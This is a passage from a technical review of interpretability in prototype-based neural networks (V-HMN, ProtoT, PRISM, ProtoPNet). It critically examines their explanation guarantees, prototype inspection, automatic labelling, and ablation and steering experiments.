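On every dataset except MNIST, the average number of prototypes needed to guarantee a class was well above the ten that Soria and colleagues treat as the usual number to display. They conclude that nearly all of the original explanations for these models are misleading, or "optimistic". On CIFAR-100, guaranteeing a class took about nine-tenths of the memory.

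The geometric method sometimes gave shorter explanations. On CIFAR-10, the triangle-inequality version needed an average of 8.7 region-prototype pairs, or 6.6 when the prediction was correct. The networks for larger images divide each picture into more regions, and their explanations were much longer, averaging about 10,650 pairs on CUB200. For the misclassified birds in the sample, the algorithm had to include all 98,000 possible pairs to guarantee the network's answer.

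This standard is probably more demanding than a person needs. The algorithms allow for every combination of scores within their limits, including combinations that no real photograph could produce. For example, the worst case may assume that a bird has both a perfect royal penguin's beak and a perfect emperor's beak, even though this may never happen. The figures are therefore upper bounds on what a guarantee over real images would require. A short list can still correctly identify the largest contributions to a decision, but it generally cannot rule out that another image with the same displayed matches would get a different class.

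The longer explanations for mistakes are more worrying for someone who hopes to use the display to catch those mistakes. On Stanford Cars, twelve prototypes were enough on average when the network was right, close to the usual ten, but the average was 141 when it was wrong. Soria and colleagues suggest that the length itself could warn of uncertainty, which a display with a fixed number of prototypes would hide.

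## What inspection of the slots shows

The guarantees and limits above hold whatever the slots contain, so finding out whether people can interpret the slots requires inspecting trained ones, usually by collecting the inputs that match them best. This takes fairly little effort and leaves the network unchanged. But among thousands of slots, a few will probably look meaningful whatever the network has learned, so the results depend on how researchers chose the slots they display.

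### The retrieved pictures in V-HMN

V-HMN's slots hold vectors, not pictures, so inspecting them requires displaying the training examples that the vectors came from. The main figure in *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* does this for four categories: automobile, ship, dog and deer. In each test picture, a red box marks the patch with the largest weight in the final average that goes to the classifier, and the figure shows the nearest stored examples from the local and global banks. The patches are 8 by 8 pixels instead of the usual 4 by 4 to make them easier to see.

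The local matches came from other pictures of the same class and had similar structures. For automobiles and ships, they also tended to lie at similar positions in the picture. The global matches showed dogs and deer in different poses and from different viewpoints. The designers conclude that the local memory links corresponding parts of objects, while the global memory supplies context about the whole scene.

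Their rule for picking the patch is good because it kept them from choosing whichever patch had the most convincing match. But they don't explain how they picked the test pictures, which they describe only as representative. The figure also ranks the stored examples by closeness without giving their retrieval weights. If many slots share the weight, the few shown may have contributed little to the retrieved vector.

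### How often the top slot has the right class

An appendix to the same paper reports counts instead of hand-picked pictures. The designers ran samples from three datasets through the network and recorded how often the slot with the highest retrieval weight in the last layer came from the input's own class, and how often at least one of the top five did. The chance rates in the table assume that the network draws slots at random from banks with equal numbers of slots for every class.

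| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Local bank, top slot | 30.87% | 1.92% | 35.73% |
| Global bank, top slot | 36.32% | 7.82% | 68.80% |
| Chance, top slot | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Local bank, any of top five | 61.38% | 6.73% | 73.44% |
| Global bank, any of top five | 81.43% | 24.19% | 96.24% |
| Chance, any of top five | about 41% | about 4.9% | about 41% |

The appendix calculates the top-five chance rate with ten classes as five times 10%, or 50%. This counts a read twice if two of its five slots have the right class. If the draws are independent, the chance that all five miss is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance of at least one hit is about 41%. The correction helps V-HMN, since it puts the local rate of 61% on CIFAR-10 about 20 points above chance instead of 11.

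Every hit rate is above chance, and the global bank's rates are always higher than the local bank's. But the top local slot comes from the wrong class about 69% of the time on CIFAR-10 and about 98% of the time on CIFAR-100. The designers take the hit rates as evidence that the network refines its representations towards stored memories of the same class. The CIFAR-100 result is weak evidence for this, since even the global bank's top slot comes from the wrong class 92% of the time.

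The matches in the figure's four pictures therefore look much cleaner than those in a typical read. If each picture had a 31% chance of a same-class local match, all four would have one only about 1% of the time. The comparison is rough because the figure uses larger patches and only the most heavily weighted patch of each picture, and those patches may well match better than average.

A match from the wrong class can still be a good visual match. A patch of sky above a ship may closely resemble a patch of sky behind an aeroplane, so a network could reasonably retrieve one for the other. The low local rates therefore don't show that people would reject the matches. This argument is weaker for the global bank, because its query summarises the whole picture.

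The designers also passed every input from the first class of each dataset through the network and averaged the retrieval weights in the last layer. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the highest average weights fell in the first tenth of the slots, which belong to that class. They saw no such pattern on CIFAR-100, where each class has only 1% of the slots. Averaging can reveal a tendency too weak to make individual reads easy to interpret, and the hit rates suggest that this is happening here.

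### An unstated memory state

It is unclear which version of the memory produced the hit rates. V-HMN's main training recipe for small images uses MixUp and CutMix, which combine pairs of images and their labels. The network learns from the combined images but does not write them into its class-indexed slots, because they don't belong to a single class. The sample memories are therefore empty after training with this recipe.

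For some experiments, the designers filled the memories either by training without the combined pictures or by keeping the main training method and running ordinary labelled pictures through the network after each pass over the training data. The designers do not say in the appendix with the hit rates which version they measured. The rates are so far above chance that the slots probably held real examples, so it was presumably one of the filled versions.

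The choice matters because the two versions with filled memories perform quite differently. Training without combined pictures gives 91.11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 65.45% on CIFAR-100, compared with 93.56% and 75.86% for the main recipe. In both versions, the network's decision is correct far more often than the class of its top slot, and a reader who guessed the decision from that class would usually be wrong.

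### Whether the same slot comes back

The case for persistent slots assumes that a person can learn what a slot means and recognise it when the network retrieves it again. V-HMN's designers tested something close to this by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 test pictures and checking whether the top slot for the noisy picture was among the top five for the clean one. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, it was for only about 20% of the pictures. Covering a 16-by-16-pixel block, a quarter of the picture, reduced the figure to below 20%.

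However, the replacement slots had similar contents. The average cosine similarity between the old and new top slots was about 0.9 at a noise level of 0.07. It stayed above 0.9 even when a block covered 39% of the picture. The designers conclude that the network switches between neighbouring prototypes with similar meanings.

This is plausible, but a cosine of 0.9 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two randomly chosen slots are. If all the vectors in a bank point in roughly the same direction, even unrelated slots will have a high cosine. The designers don't report that baseline. If their interpretation is right, people should probably name groups of neighbouring slots instead of individual ones, because the slot number changes too easily.

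### How the Prototype Transformer routes text

No one appears to have named V-HMN's 21,000 slots one by one, which would be a large job. The Prototype Transformer (ProtoT) is more manageable because even its larger version has only 384 prototypes, 32 in each of 12 layers. Yordanov and colleagues trained it on about 339,000 web documents and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

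Each prototype controls one channel through which earlier tokens pass information to later ones. Let $x_j$ be the representation of token $j$ and $P_k$ the prototype for channel $k$. A write gate decides how much of the token goes into each channel:

$$w_{j,k} = \operatorname{softmax}_k\!\left(\frac{x_j\cdot P_k}{\tau_w}\right).$$

The learned temperature $\tau_w$ controls how sharply the gate favours the best match. The softmax runs over the 32 prototypes, so each token divides a total weight of 1 among the channels. Each channel then keeps an average of what the earlier tokens wrote:

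$$c_{i,k} = \frac{\sum_{j<i}\beta_k^{\,i-j}\,w_{j,k}\,Vx_j}{\sum_{j<i}\beta_k^{\,i-j}\,w_{j,k}}.$$

Here $V$ is a learned linear map, and $\beta_k$ is a learned number between 0 and 1 that makes older tokens count for less. A channel with a half-life of five tokens, for example, gives a token ten places further back a quarter of the weight, other things being equal. Finally, a read gate compares the current token with the same prototypes and mixes the channel averages:

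$$y_i = U\sum_{k=1}^{32}\operatorname{softmax}_k\!\left(\frac{Wx_i\cdot P_k}{\tau_r}\right)c_{i,k}.$$

$U$ and $W$ are also learned maps, and $\tau_r$ is the read gate's own temperature. The average covers only the tokens before $i$, so the current token can't read its own contribution. The current token can still reach later layers through the skip connection around the module.

Yordanov and colleagues give a reason to expect this arrangement to produce readable channels. If a channel receives two unrelated kinds of content, its average blurs them together and becomes less useful, so training should favour channels that specialise.

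A display that pairs tokens with prototypes would highlight different words depending on whether it used the read gate or the write gate. Yordanov and colleagues found that reading tends to peak one token before writing. In a sentence about choosing a fall protection system, one prototype's read gate peaked at "fall" and its write gate at "protection". They suggest that the read gate anticipates what is coming and the write gate then stores it.

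### How ProtoT's concepts got their names

To find out what a prototype responds to, Yordanov and colleagues added up its write-gate activity over each sequence in the validation texts and read the sequences with the highest totals. Prototype 7 in layer 9 consistently responded to passages containing words such as "women" and "girls", so they identified it with the concept "female". Prototype 18 in the same layer responded strongly to words such as "man" and "boy", though they say it only partially encodes "male". They chose prototype 2 as a control because it had no clear connection with gender.

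Yordanov and colleagues picked these three for what they appeared to represent, so we can't judge from them how readable a typical prototype is. To measure that, they had the language model GPT-5.1 score all 384. For each prototype, GPT-5.1 received the ten sequences with the highest activity and the most active tokens in each. It named the main theme, counted the unrelated themes, and gave two scores from 1 to 10. One score was for how many of the sequences contained the main theme, and the other, "disentanglement", was for how clearly that theme stood apart from the others.

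The average scores were 6.52 for disentanglement and 7.88 for coverage. As a baseline, Yordanov and colleagues put 384 random sets of ten sentences through the same procedure, and these scored 3.20 and 4.03. The difference is good evidence that the prototypes respond to something more consistent than chance. But the baseline also shows that GPT-5.1 readily finds themes, since it found a moderately common theme even in random sentences.

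On average, GPT-5.1 found 3.86 unrelated themes per prototype, compared with 6.97 for the random sets, so a single name usually leaves something out. The averages don't show how many of the 384 prototypes have one clear theme. Yordanov and colleagues say that most score highly for disentanglement but some still have several meanings, and they advise treating the labels as approximations.

Prototype 21 in layer 0, one of the published examples chosen at random, responds to negative contractions such as "don't", "can't" and "isn't". All ten of its top sequences contained one, though their subjects were as different as libertarians, bees and ostriches. The theme is very clear, but it is a feature of grammar. More generally, Yordanov and colleagues found that early layers tend to capture surface patterns and later layers more abstract ones.

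A prototype's half-life may also indicate its role. One prototype with a half-life of about five tokens responded to short function-word phrases such as "in the", while another with a half-life of about twelve responded to expressions of change such as "converted to". Across the prototypes, the correlation between half-life and repetition among the most active tokens was −0.22. The negative sign is consistent with short-lived channels carrying local patterns, but the correlation is too weak to make half-life a good guide to any individual prototype.

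Yordanov and colleagues also trained two more models from different random starting points and looked for a prototype that responded to COVID-19. They found one in each, which makes it less likely that the original arose by chance. The prototypes were in layers 1, 7 and 6 of the three models, so someone who has worked out what the slots in one model respond to has to start again with the next.

A channel can seem more specific to one theme than it is if we look only at its top ten sequences. Each token's write weights add up to 1 over 32 channels, so the average channel in a layer receives about 3% of the total write weight. Words like "women" and "girls" surely make up much less than 3% of web text. Unless the "female" channel gets far less than an average share, most of what it receives must be about something else. GPT-5.1 scored each theme on the same ten sequences it had used to find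 it, so its scores aren't much evidence about the rest of what the channel receives. A better test would use a prototype's name to predict which new texts activate it.

### Grounding and specificity in PRISM

PRISM allows more exact measurements because each of its prototypes has nearby training examples and a fixed signature of favoured word pieces. Ley and colleagues measured how clustering affects both in a 124-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The standard version has 1,024 prototypes and activates up to 16 at each position.

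They measure grounding by "coverage", the average cosine similarity between each prototype and its closest token representation in a large sample of validation text.

The measure of specificity is a weighted rank. It averages the correct next word's rank in the signature of each active prototype, giving more weight to the prototypes that contribute more to that word. If two prototypes contribute equally and rank the word 4th and 26th, the weighted rank is 15. A low value means that the prototypes supporting a word have it near the top of their signatures, where a person would see it.

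| Version of the model | Coverage | Weighted rank | Cross-entropy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No clustering | 0.179 | 61.6 | 1.2435 |
| Mild clustering | 0.942 | 12.8 | 1.2448 |
| Standard clustering | 0.987 | 15.4 | 1.2513 |
| Strong clustering | 0.997 | 11.7 | 1.2734 |
| Standard, up to 8 active | 0.989 | 5.3 | 1.2528 |
| Standard, up to 32 active | 0.985 | 44.3 | 1.2502 |
| Standard, 4,096 prototypes | 0.823 | 8.1 | 1.2523 |

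Cross-entropy measures prediction error, so lower is better. Standard clustering raises it from 1.2435 to 1.2513, which increases the model's average uncertainty about the next word by only about 0.8%. Standard clustering also produces the large rise in coverage mentioned earlier and improves the weighted rank from 61.6 to 15.4. Mild clustering achieves most of the gain in coverage and a slightly better rank, with an even smaller increase in cross-entropy.

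One of the clustering terms directly rewards prototypes for being close to token representations, so the rise in coverage mainly confirms that the training worked as intended. The improvement in weighted rank is more informative because no term in the objective rewards it. The two measures can also diverge: with 4,096 prototypes, coverage falls to 0.823 but the weighted rank improves to 8.1.

Individual cases vary widely around these averages. In a story where a girl makes a cake for her best friend's birthday, the top prototype without clustering favours "tiger", "gorilla" and "child". With standard clustering, it favours "cake", "pastry" and "batter", and the weighted rank improves from 198 to 6. But when the next word is "dragon", the standard model has a weighted rank of about 360, and its top prototype favours "story", "bird" and "and". When only eight prototypes can be active, one of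 them favours "dragon", "knight" and "king". Ley and colleagues selected these examples to illustrate the effect of each setting. The dragon case shows that a model with a good average can still give an unhelpful explanation of a particular word.

### One prediction worked through

In Ley and colleagues' fullest example, the story about Timmy, the breakdown of the scores linked four prototypes to words such as "bit", "help" and "love". They also retrieved training passages near each prototype, so readers can check whether the passages fit the words it supports. The passages near P884, which supports "love" and "effort", involve care, love, effort and creativity.

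Together, the scores and passages give a fairly detailed account of why the model predicts several words. "Bit" completes a common phrase, while "help" gets support both as something practical and as something one person gives another. The model's probabilities alone would not separate those reasons. The account is incomplete, though, because the figure combines the other 12 active prototypes and the residual in a single column, and it doesn't identify a prototype behind "glue", another likely prediction and perhaps the most literal way to fix something.

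### Prototypes added to a finished model

Ley and colleagues also tested whether readable prototypes were already present in an ordinary language model. They took a finished TinyStories model, replaced its output with PRISM's, and trained the prototypes and output matrix. In some versions they also trained a small adapter that modified the final representation.

With only the output matrix and prototypes trained, the model still predicted well. Its cross-entropy was 1.227, slightly better than the 1.251 of the model that had learned its prototypes from scratch. Grounding was much weaker, with a coverage of 0.358 under the full prototype objective, compared with 0.987 in that model. The best coverage in any of these versions was 0.473. The prototypes also supplied only 60% to 72% of the positive support for the correct next word, compared with 94% in the model trained from scratch.

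The well-grounded prototypes are largely a product of training the whole network with them in place. This is encouraging for designers who want readable networks, but discouraging for anyone hoping to use PRISM's prototypes to read an existing one. The prototypes describe the organisation that PRISM's training creates, and an ordinary network that makes equally good predictions may be organised differently.

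Even in the model trained from scratch, many prototypes seem to have broad roles. Ley and colleagues sampled pairs of tokens and found that 26.8% had no active prototype in common, up from 6.6% without clustering. If each token activated 16 prototypes at random, with all prototypes equally likely, about 78% of pairs would have none in common. The gap implies that some prototypes are active very often. In a larger bank of 4,096, the most active 5% of prototypes accounted for about 65% of joint activity even with strong clustering. These prototypes are likely to be harder to name than one for cakes, and they will appear in many explanations.

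### Automatic labels and what they leave out

PRISM's largest model has 16,384 prototypes, too many to name by hand. Ley and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 write a short name and description for each one, based mainly on the top words in its signature and summaries of the passages that activate it most. The researchers looked through the results and defined a set of broad categories. Claude then assigned each prototype a category, a syntactic role and, where one applied, a more specific subject tag.

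Ley and colleagues intend these labels only as lightweight summaries of surface behaviour, for convenience in navigating the bank. The caution is justified, because the labels can sound broader than the evidence behind them. P8630, for example, is labelled "psychological concepts", but its nearest training passages end in phrases such as "a sense of", and the words it favours are "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership". A more exact label might be "words that follow 'a sense of'".

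They also published a gallery with one prototype from each broad category, favoring those whose signatures and training passages visibly matched. The gallery is therefore good evidence that readable prototypes exist, but a poor guide to how common they are. It includes prototypes for medical imaging, bodies of water, the start of a web address, and the verb after "For more information, please".

Two of the gallery's examples show that a readable prototype may explain little. P2065 completes place names. One of its training passages mentions the Riverwalk "in San", which is in San Antonio, but the top words in the prototype's signature are "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio", in that order. P13218 favours years. One of its passages concerns America's entry into the Second World War, but its signature ranks 1945 above the correct answer, 1941. In both cases, a person can easily see what kind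 of word the prototype supports, but other prototypes or the residual must raise the correct word above the alternatives.

Inspection shows that trained networks contain readable slots, most convincingly in PRISM and in ProtoT's comparison with random sentences. Researchers cannot tell from inspection alone whether those slots drive the networks' decisions. To test that, they have to change what a network retrieves and see whether its answers change.

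## What happens when retrieval is removed or altered

A network may retrieve a stored automobile for every picture of a car even if its answer does not depend on that retrieval. If the encoder already separates cars from everything else, its output may determine both the retrieved slots and the answer, without the slots affecting the answer. The retrieved slots would look the same if the answer did depend on them. An intervention can distinguish the two cases by changing what the network retrieves while keeping the picture and the trained parameters fixed. Any change in the answer must then come from the change in retrieval.

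A weakness of deleting retrieval is that it could ruin a network's output even when the retrieved vector carries no information about the input. For example, if a memory returned the same vector for every picture, the later layers would still have learned to work with that vector present. More generally, a network may fail simply because its internal inputs are unlike any in training.

Removing retrieved content gives the later layers less familiar input than replacing it with other stored content, so researchers can partly guard against this problem by using a replacement. They can also train a separate network that never reads a memory. This tests whether the task requires a memory, not whether the original network depends on one, since a network can come to depend on a memory it could have learned to do without. The V-HMN paper reports both tests.

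### Switching off V-HMN's memory

*Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* reports these tests in an appendix. The designers ran the same test pictures through the same trained networks with normal retrieval and with five different disruptions. They switched off the local reads, the global reads or both, shuffled the features of the stored vectors, or retrieved random slots instead of the best matches.

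The retrieval tests covered the two versions of the network that had filled memories. One was trained only on ordinary pictures, and the other was trained with the main recipe of strong augmentation, which includes MixUp and CutMix. Each CIFAR-10 cell gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points, followed by the share of predictions that changed.

| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary pictures only | Strong augmentation, filled memory |
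|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy with normal retrieval | 91.11% | 93.56% |
| No local reads | 61.94 / 70.86% | 1.24 / 3.95% |
| No global reads | 0.70 / 3.35% | 0.05 / 0.28% |
| Neither | 66.17 / 75.27% | 1.23 / 3.98% |
| Shuffled memory | 42.69 / 50.80% | 14.69 / 19.32% |
| Random slots | 16.34 / 23.31% | 23.71 / 28.84% |

Removing the memory from the network trained on ordinary pictures lowers its accuracy by 66 points, to about 25%, where guessing would give 10%. Retrieving random slots instead lowers it by only 16 points. Since random slots have no particular connection to the picture, most of the 66-point loss probably comes from the absence of any normal memory vector, as in the example of the constant vector. The 16-point loss is a better guide to how much it matters which slots the network retrieves. Even that may be too high, since a random slot can push the representation towards a wrong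 class as well as withhold the right content.

With strong augmentation, the network hardly needs its memory. Switching off every read lowers performance by 1.23 points and changes about 4% of predictions, so the bypass paths evidently carry nearly everything required for the decision. However, shuffling the memory lowers performance by 14.69 points, and random retrieval lowers it by 23.71. On the random-retrieval test alone, this network would appear to rely on its memory more than the other network does, but the removal test shows the opposite.

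Damage from scrambling shows that a network's memory can affect its output. It isn't evidence that the network relies on what the memory normally contains, because a network that would perform well without its memory can still make errors when the contents are scrambled.

The global bank has very little effect in either version. With strong augmentation, switching it off changes fewer than 3 predictions in 1,000. This is a problem for the display of retrieved pictures, because the global bank's list is the more convincing of the two, with top slots that more often come from the right class, but it affects the prediction less.

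The versions differ less on CIFAR-100. For the network trained on ordinary pictures, removing both reads lowers accuracy by 19.95 points and changes 48.49% of predictions, while using random slots lowers accuracy by 13.45 points. With strong augmentation and a filled memory, accuracy falls by 3.74 points with removal, 11.11 with shuffling and 10.74 with random slots.

Removal also changes 15.15% of that network's predictions on CIFAR-100, about four times the fall in accuracy, so many of the changes must replace one wrong answer with another or correct a mistake. The share of changed predictions is more relevant than accuracy to explaining why the network gave a particular answer, and by that measure the memory has a noticeable effect when there are a hundred classes.

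The designers conclude that the retrieved slots are functionally relevant. The results also further support their caution about treating the slots as full explanations, because the slots' importance depends heavily on how the network was trained.

### The memory that nobody filled

V-HMN's best results come from a version not shown in the table, which uses strong augmentation and leaves the example banks empty. The designers mark the disruption tests for that version as "not applicable" because it had no stored examples to remove.

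The paper also describes networks trained without retrieval or refinement but with the same number of parameters. These figures come from different parts of the paper and are more informative side by side.

| Version, all with strong augmentation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No retrieval or refinement | 93.56% | 75.84% |
| One refinement step, as in the main results | 93.94% | 76.58% |
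| Same recipe in the disruption study, memory empty | 93.67% | 75.83% |
| Same recipe in the disruption study, memory filled | 93.56% | 75.86% |

The designers write in one appendix that leaving out refinement "substantially hurts" performance, but in another they call the drop small and say that retrieval is not required for basic recognition. The figures support the second description. A single refinement step adds 0.38 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.74 on CIFAR-100.

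Even those gains are uncertain. In the disruption study, the networks with an empty memory, a memory filled with real examples, and no retrieval all had almost exactly the same accuracy, so filling the memory made no measurable difference under this recipe. The designers don't explain why the same recipe did better in the main results.

It is also unclear what refinement does when the memory is empty. If the empty slots contain zeros, as newly created storage usually does, the retrieved vector $m$ is zero and the refinement step becomes

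$$z + \beta(0 - z) = (1-\beta)z.$$

The network then only shrinks its own representation by a constant factor. This could still affect training, but stored examples couldn't have caused the gain.

The same doubt affects two other results that the designers present in favour of retrieval. A refinement step raised average accuracy on pictures with added noise, blocked-out squares or altered contrast from 71.65% to 73.79%, and a further step raised it to 74.35%. In a separate comparison, the usual softmax retrieval scored slightly better than taking the nearest slot or averaging the top five. The softmax figures in that comparison are identical to the main results, so they presumably come from the same networks. It is hard to see how the choice of retrieval rule could matter if those networks had nothing to retrieve.

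V-HMN beat the other models of similar size in its designers' tests. But its best accuracy and its retrieved pictures come from different trained networks, so that accuracy is not a reason to trust the pictures.

### PRISM without its prototypes

The effect is much larger in PRISM, the language model with prototypes at its output. Ley and colleagues tested the standard model trained on children's stories, which had a cross-entropy of 1.251. Removing everything the prototypes contribute raised cross-entropy by 8.076, while removing the residual raised it by 0.636.

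These numbers are easier to judge as perplexities. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the cross-entropy, and is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. The complete model has a perplexity of about 3.5. Removing the residual raises it to 6.6, while removing the prototypes raises it to about 11,000, at which point the model can no longer predict anything useful. The predictions evidently depend mostly on the prototypes, although the residual matters more than its small size might suggest.

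The version of PRISM trained without clustering gives almost the same result. Removing its prototypes raises cross-entropy by 7.921, and removing its residual raises it by 0.610. Its poorly grounded prototypes matter just as much to the output, even though they are considerably harder to read, so this result doesn't clearly support the explanations that PRISM displays.

The two results are so close because, in both versions, the selected prototypes add up to nearly the whole of the final representation $z_t$. Deleting their sum deletes most of $z_t$, and a language model will fail without most of its final representation, whichever vectors are used to describe it. Whether prototypes affect the model's output is therefore a separate question from whether people can interpret them, and a prototype model needs separate evidence for each.

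Removing the residual raises cross-entropy by 0.951 when up to 8 prototypes are active, but by only 0.196 when up to 64 are active. However, the correct word's weighted rank worsens from 5.3 to 43.1 over the same range.

Removing one prototype at a time would more closely test an explanation that names a few of them. But for a single next word in PRISM, the exact split of the logits already gives the effect of removing a prototype, as long as the residual stays fixed. Experiments on single prototypes become informative when the model writes longer text, where one changed word affects the next, or when the prototypes are inside the network and many later layers act on what they return.

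### Editing single prototypes in ProtoT

ProtoT has prototypes in every layer. Yordanov and colleagues tested whether the prototypes with apparent meanings do what their names suggest by disabling them one at a time and measuring the probability of a related word. They disabled a prototype by replacing it with random numbers or by setting its write gate or read gate to zero.

The test of the "female" prototype started with the sentence that activated its write gate most strongly, which was about inequalities facing women and girls in sport. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote six similar sentences. Cases where the tested model gave the target word a probability below 1% were dropped, which left five sentences for "women". The table shows how closing the write gate changed the probability of "women". The changes are relative, so a fall of 16.60% from a probability of 3.21% leaves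 about 2.68%.

| Subject of the sentence | Starting probability | "Female" prototype off | "Male" prototype off | Control off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inequalities in sport (original) | 3.21% | −16.60% | +16.95% | +2.30% |
| Empowerment in science | 4.24% | +1.43% | +7.09% | +0.35% |
| Protection of rights | 13.54% | −2.29% | −1.03% | −0.22% |
| Equal opportunities | 10.14% | +3.45% | +2.20% | +0.49% |
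| Effects of climate change | 11.87% | −1.65% | −2.61% | −0.32% |

The first row fits the prototypes' names very well. Disabling the "female" prototype makes "women" less likely, disabling the "male" prototype makes "women" more likely, and the control has little effect. Yordanov and colleagues conclude that the prototypes interact, with "male" inhibiting female words.

The other rows are much less clear. The average fall for the "female" prototype is 3.13%, but that fall comes from the original sentence. Across the other four sentences, the average change is a rise of about 0.2%. The researchers had selected the original sentence because it activated this prototype most, so we'd expect it to show the largest effect, not a typical one.

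In the original sentence, closing the write gate lowered the probability of "women" by 16.60%, while closing the read gate raised it by 7.57%. Yet Yordanov and colleagues describe closing either gate as equivalent to removing the whole channel. They suggest that the write gate is often the main bottleneck for storing a concept, but that doesn't explain why the effects were opposite.

Perplexity changed very little in these tests, by 0.29% for the original sentence with the write gate closed. Yordanov and colleagues take this as evidence that the edits are highly "surgical". It is good evidence that the edits do not greatly damage the sentences tested. But the edits usually had little effect on the target word too, and an edit that does almost nothing will barely change perplexity.

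A prototype for New Zealand gave the most consistent result. Closing its write gate lowered the probability of "Zealand" after "New" in all four test sentences, by 21.54% in the largest case and 9.96% on average. Perplexity rose by 1.62% on average, so this edit had somewhat larger side effects than the one for "women".

The COVID-19 prototypes, which appeared in three separately trained models, gave the least consistent results. In one model, closing the write gate lowered the probability of "COVID" by 21.97% in one sentence and raised it by 27.32% in another. The published average is a fall of 4.52%, but it includes only the most negative result among the three models for each sentence. The average of all 41 results is a fall of about 0.2%.

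Yordanov and colleagues acknowledge that these effects vary more than those for gender. The edits show that a prototype can respond reliably to a subject without reliably making the model more likely to mention that subject.

### Whether ProtoT's routing matters

In another experiment, Yordanov and colleagues altered the retrieval weights without disabling anything. They took 3,500 pairs of sentences that had the same meaning but differed in form, such as by a typing error, a synonym or a missing comma, and measured how much the model's predictions differed within each pair. They then ran the altered sentence again with the gate weights from the original to see whether the predictions moved back.

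This reduced the average gap between predictions by about 19% for differences in punctuation and about 11% for typing errors. For the other five kinds of difference, the gap changed by less than 5% in either direction. The paper's conclusion is that the prototypes overall contribute to robustness. The results suggest to me that the weights play a more modest role, since most of the change in the model's predictions must come through the content that passes through the channels or through the skip connections.

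ProtoT also has a built-in indicator of whether a layer uses its prototypes. Each layer multiplies the output of its prototype module by a learned number, called the alpha gate, before adding it to the skip connection. The gate starts at 1. If it falls quickly during training, Yordanov and colleagues take that as strong evidence that the layer's prototypes aren't contributing to the prediction.

This happened in the first layer of their small six-layer model when they left out three features of the final design. The gate fell to 0.261, and a single prototype received 37% of the routing weight. With all three features, the gate stayed at 0.672, the largest share was about 8%, and perplexity improved from 149.9 to 133.3. The most important of the three was a short filter that combines each token's content with that of the four tokens before it. When they left out only the filter, the gate was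 0.354.

The example shows that training can route information around a set of prototypes, and that a designer can detect and correct this. The gate is only a rough indicator, because it multiplies a vector that has passed through the learned map $U$, so halving the gate and doubling $U$ would leave the network's output unchanged. A low gate value is a reason to run a removal test, which is still needed when the value is high.

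### Correcting a bird classifier by hand

If prototypes affect decisions, someone who finds a bad one should be able to fix the network by changing that prototype. Researchers tried this with ProtoPNet several years before the current language models. In *But that's not why*, Gerstenberger, Wiegand and colleagues (2022) trained ProtoPNet on the usual 200 bird species and found that an average of 206 of its 2,000 prototypes came from image patches with no bird in them. Many of these had substantial weights in the last layer, so the network was using the background as evidence for species.

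The simpler of the two remedies compared was to delete the background prototypes and retrain the last layer. Accuracy fell from 77.8% to 77.0% on deletion and recovered to 77.6% after retraining. The remaining loss was not statistically significant over ten runs. The network was evidently about as accurate without a tenth of its prototypes, even though it had given them weight.

The other remedy was to move the bad prototypes elsewhere. When a user rejects a prototype, the method stores a copy as an "antitype", and further training penalises any prototype for being close to an antitype. The penalty is ProtoPNet's similarity function, rescaled to equal 1 when a prototype and an antitype coincide. After each round of training and projection, the user checks the prototypes again.

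More than one round was necessary. After the first, between 38 and 77 prototypes still showed only background, but none showed the same patch as before, because the network had switched to other parts of the scenery. After five rounds, no background prototypes remained, and the number that overlapped at least three-quarters with a bird had risen from 1,077 to 1,583. Accuracy had fallen by about three points, to 74.9%.

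This loss is larger than the loss from deletion, probably because the antitypes exclude larger areas of the representation space. Another reason may be that the background helps identify the species, since some birds live on water and others in trees. Gerstenberger and colleagues note that the irrelevant features in these photographs correlate naturally with the species. Removing those features makes the classifier slightly less accurate, but gives its correct predictions a better basis.

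The procedure needed about 350 clicks, far less work than outlining the bird in some 6,200 training images. The researchers simulated the user's clicks with the outlines that come with the dataset, and they counted any overlap with the bird as acceptable. A real user would be less consistent and would have to judge the prototypes by eye. Related work by Andrea Bontempelli and colleagues, presented at the ICLR conference in 2023, tested the removal of artefacts that researchers had deliberately added to the images.

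### Suppressing a subject in PRISM

By 2026 the same idea had reached language models. Ley and colleagues tried to stop the 1.6-billion-parameter PRISM from writing sexual content without retraining it. They searched the prototypes' signatures for a list of keywords and found 86 matches among the 16,384 prototypes. At every step of writing, they then changed the logits by

$$\Delta \ell_t = -5\sum_{p\in S} \tilde{a}_{t,p}\,Wp,$$

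where $S$ is the set of 86 prototypes and $\tilde{a}_{t,p}$ is the current activation of prototype $p$.

Another language model, Mistral Small, scored 50,000 pairs of texts, with one text in each pair generated with the change and the other without it. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score for sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154. Average text quality was practically the same, at 1.010 and 1.003 on a similar scale. For the 555 pairs in which the original text had the maximum sexual content score of 2, the average fell to 0.144. Some of that drop would probably happen without the change, because when a text is selected for its extreme score, the model's next attempt tends to be less extreme.

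This is a large effect with few visible side effects, and it is more useful in practice than anything in the tests of V-HMN or ProtoT. But the intervention does more than remove a prototype's contribution. Subtracting the contribution once would cancel it, while subtracting it five times reverses it at four times its original strength, so that the prototype suppresses the words it used to promote. The experiment therefore shows that the prototypes are an effective way to control the model, but not how much of its original behaviour depended on them.

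The keyword search also makes the result harder to interpret. Ley and colleagues chose prototypes whose signatures favour the keywords, so subtracting those signatures necessarily makes the keywords less likely. They stress that they use the keywords only to find the prototypes and never ban individual words. A comparison with a direct penalty on the same keywords would help to show what the prototypes add. They might add a good deal, because each signature covers the whole vocabulary and the subtraction applies only when the context activates the prototype.

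Ley and colleagues describe suppression as effectively removing the influence of part of the training data. This seems too strong, given the limits they acknowledge elsewhere, because the underlying transformer learned from the same data, and suppressing prototypes at the output does not change what it learned.

### Boosting and suppressing prototypes to fix answers

In their other experiment, the researchers trained a small "controller" to correct PRISM's answers to multiple-choice questions without changing the language model. For each possible answer, the controller adds a correction to the model's own score. This correction is a weighted sum of features of the active prototypes. The controller learns the weights from questions with known answers, and the researchers test it on different questions.

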